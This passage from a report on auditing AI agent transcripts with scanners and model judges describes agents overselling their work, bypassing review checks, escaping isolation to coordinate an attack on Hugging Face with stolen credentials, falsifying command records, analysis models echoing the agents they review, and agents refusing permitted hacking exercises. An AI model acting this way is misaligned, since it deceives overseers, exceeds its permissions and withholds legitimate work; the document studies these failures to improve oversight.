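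The milder flags were checked even less, because the second model reviewed only the severe ones. On SWE-chat, Opus 5 flagged about 1,660 sessions for overselling, a rate of 34.7%, and called only about 86 of them severe. Human annotators on SWE-chat found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. The closeness of the two rates is mildly reassuring, but their units and definitions differ.

#### What the rates leave out

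Transluce designed its checks mainly to remove false alarms from the severe cases. It says less about cases the judge missed, though it acknowledges that the agent's omissions were hard to catch. For example, an agent might say its code is ready to merge when it never started the required review, and the judge has to search the whole transcript to confirm that no review took place.

A transcript also may not show whether the behaviour mattered. Without the full code base, the researchers often couldn't tell how important a skipped test was. In some sessions, the user seemed to accept the agent's bypassing of a check, for example by asking for more changes after it had overridden the branch rules several times.

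The SWE-chat rates also depend on who contributed sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. A session with no checks can't contain evasion, so a low rate may mean that agents behaved well or that few sessions had checks.

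### An incident too large for people to read

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside reviewers tried to work out what had happened.

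The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. By comparison, the longest log in LongRCA Bench has roughly 300,000 tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a one-million-token transcript, and about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of that length.

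#### What the reviewers gave to models

The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The agents, which often managed subagents, searched for patterns, sorted messages into categories and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers found hard to check because both the reports and the original messages were difficult to interpret.

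The reviewers caught some errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers expect that other errors remain.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Asking the same model again made the account less accurate. A second analysis agent suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved it.

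GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of it. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but said they might have missed some.

#### What they sampled

The reviewers checked whether the data were complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 supports that conclusion only if they traced nearly every message, and even if they had traced all 100, the true share could be as low as 96%.

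OpenAI selected the reviewers' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that used the board without attacking anyone were less likely to be included. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected only because the agent had used the board. This set let the reviewers estimate what share of the agents joined the attack.

They had less success measuring behaviour within the transcripts. Some agents had learned to falsify the record by making one command appear in place of another. A GPT-5.6 Sol classifier found evidence of this in 96 transcripts, but the reviewers treat that number as a minimum because they knew of several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that founded the message board. All the falsified commands they found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Falsification is a problem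 for every kind of judge discussed so far, because a judge that reads only the record has to assume it is genuine.

The estimates also depended heavily on definitions. A narrow classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scoring.

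#### How confident they were

METR says its reviewers are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that no one could have done the work by hand in the time available. They also answered only a fixed set of questions, for dates OpenAI had chosen, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

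Thousands of messages and many transcripts support the claim that the agents cooperated, so a few misread passages would hardly affect it. The descriptions of individual agents' motives are less certain, because the reviewers sometimes relied on a model's summary without reading the transcript closely enough to verify it.

### Building and testing a scanner

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations have tried to make this kind of work more systematic. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use the word "scanner" for any automatic method that looks for a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword search to a model judge. They recommend the following procedure:

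1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Put the transcripts into a database and deal with incomplete ones.
3. Read some transcripts by hand, including unusual ones.
4. Turn the general question into signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Write the scanner and refine it on a small set.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results, either to flag runs or for statistical analysis.

The guide illustrates these steps with hacking exercises on which models did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the failures and found that agents were refusing parts of the task. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. So they wrote a model-based scanner with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

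Much of the advice is about the instructions given to the scanner's model. They should define each category and give examples of what does and doesn't qualify. They should also require the model to quote the passage that supports its answer, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Researchers should test the scanner again whenever they change its model.

For the comparison with human labels, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing runs from every category the scanner uses, along with borderline cases and runs it didn't flag. Ideally, the human raters should not know the scanner's results, which avoids the anchoring that may have affected several datasets described earlier.

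In the example, a scanner detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 on 400 runs that a researcher had labelled. (The guide mentions both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 when describing this test, so it is unclear which model got the score.) While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the exercise was impossible, and they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. The near-perfect score was therefore based on a definition that didn't yet cover everything they were looking for. They tested the revised scanner on the same validation set, but a fresh set would show more reliably whether it works on other runs.

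The guide lists several open questions, including how many runs a validation set needs and how much accuracy scanners lose on long transcripts.

### Estimating what a scanner misses

As with the flags in *Counsel*, reading only the flagged runs gives a scanner's precision but not its recall. A random sample of the unflagged runs can fill this gap. If F is the number of flagged runs that people confirm as faulty, U the number of unflagged runs, and m the share of the sampled unflagged runs that turn out to be faulty, then

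estimated recall = F / (F + mU)

Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 runs, and people read all 300 and confirm that 180 are faulty. They also read a random sample of 200 of the 9,700 unflagged runs and find two faulty ones. At that 1% rate, about 97 of the unflagged runs would be faulty. The scanner's estimated recall is therefore 180 / (180 + 97), or 65%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two discoveries.

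| Unflagged runs read | Faulty runs found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 50–100% |
| 200 | 2 | 65% | 34–94% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 65% | 55–75% |

Even if reviewers find no faults in 200 unflagged runs, the scanner could still be missing half of all faulty runs. Reading 2,000 runs gives a much better estimate, but would take about 1,000 hours at half an hour each.

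This calculation is easy to get wrong when the validation set contains many flagged runs. In the second row, people read 500 runs and found 182 faulty ones, of which the scanner had flagged 180, so its recall on those 500 runs is 99%. That figure is far too high for the full collection, because each unflagged run in the sample represents 48.5 runs there and has to be weighted accordingly.

Readers' mistakes also distort the estimate of the scanner's recall. If readers wrongly call 1% of sound runs faulty, they will report about two faults in 200 runs even if the scanner missed nothing, so a second person should check each reported fault. If readers overlook some faults, as people often do, the scanner's true recall is lower than the estimate.

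Researchers can use their time better by reading more of the runs that the scanner rated as borderline. Suppose 700 of the unflagged runs are borderline and 9,000 have low ratings, and people read 200 of each. If they find 20 faulty runs among the borderline ones, they can estimate that about 70 of the 700 are faulty. But even if they find none among the low-rated runs, around 160 of the 9,000 could still be faulty. METR's monitors rarely used the middle of the scale, and o4-mini gave the run with the altered clock a 0, so people reading only borderline runs would have missed it.

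Reading even a small sample of 200 unflagged transcripts as long as those in the Hugging Face incident would take 10,000 hours, at 50 hours each. Reviewers could instead read randomly chosen passages and estimate how many contain a fault the scanner missed. This would work for a falsified command visible in one place, but not for a fault that reviewers can recognize only by connecting passages far apart.
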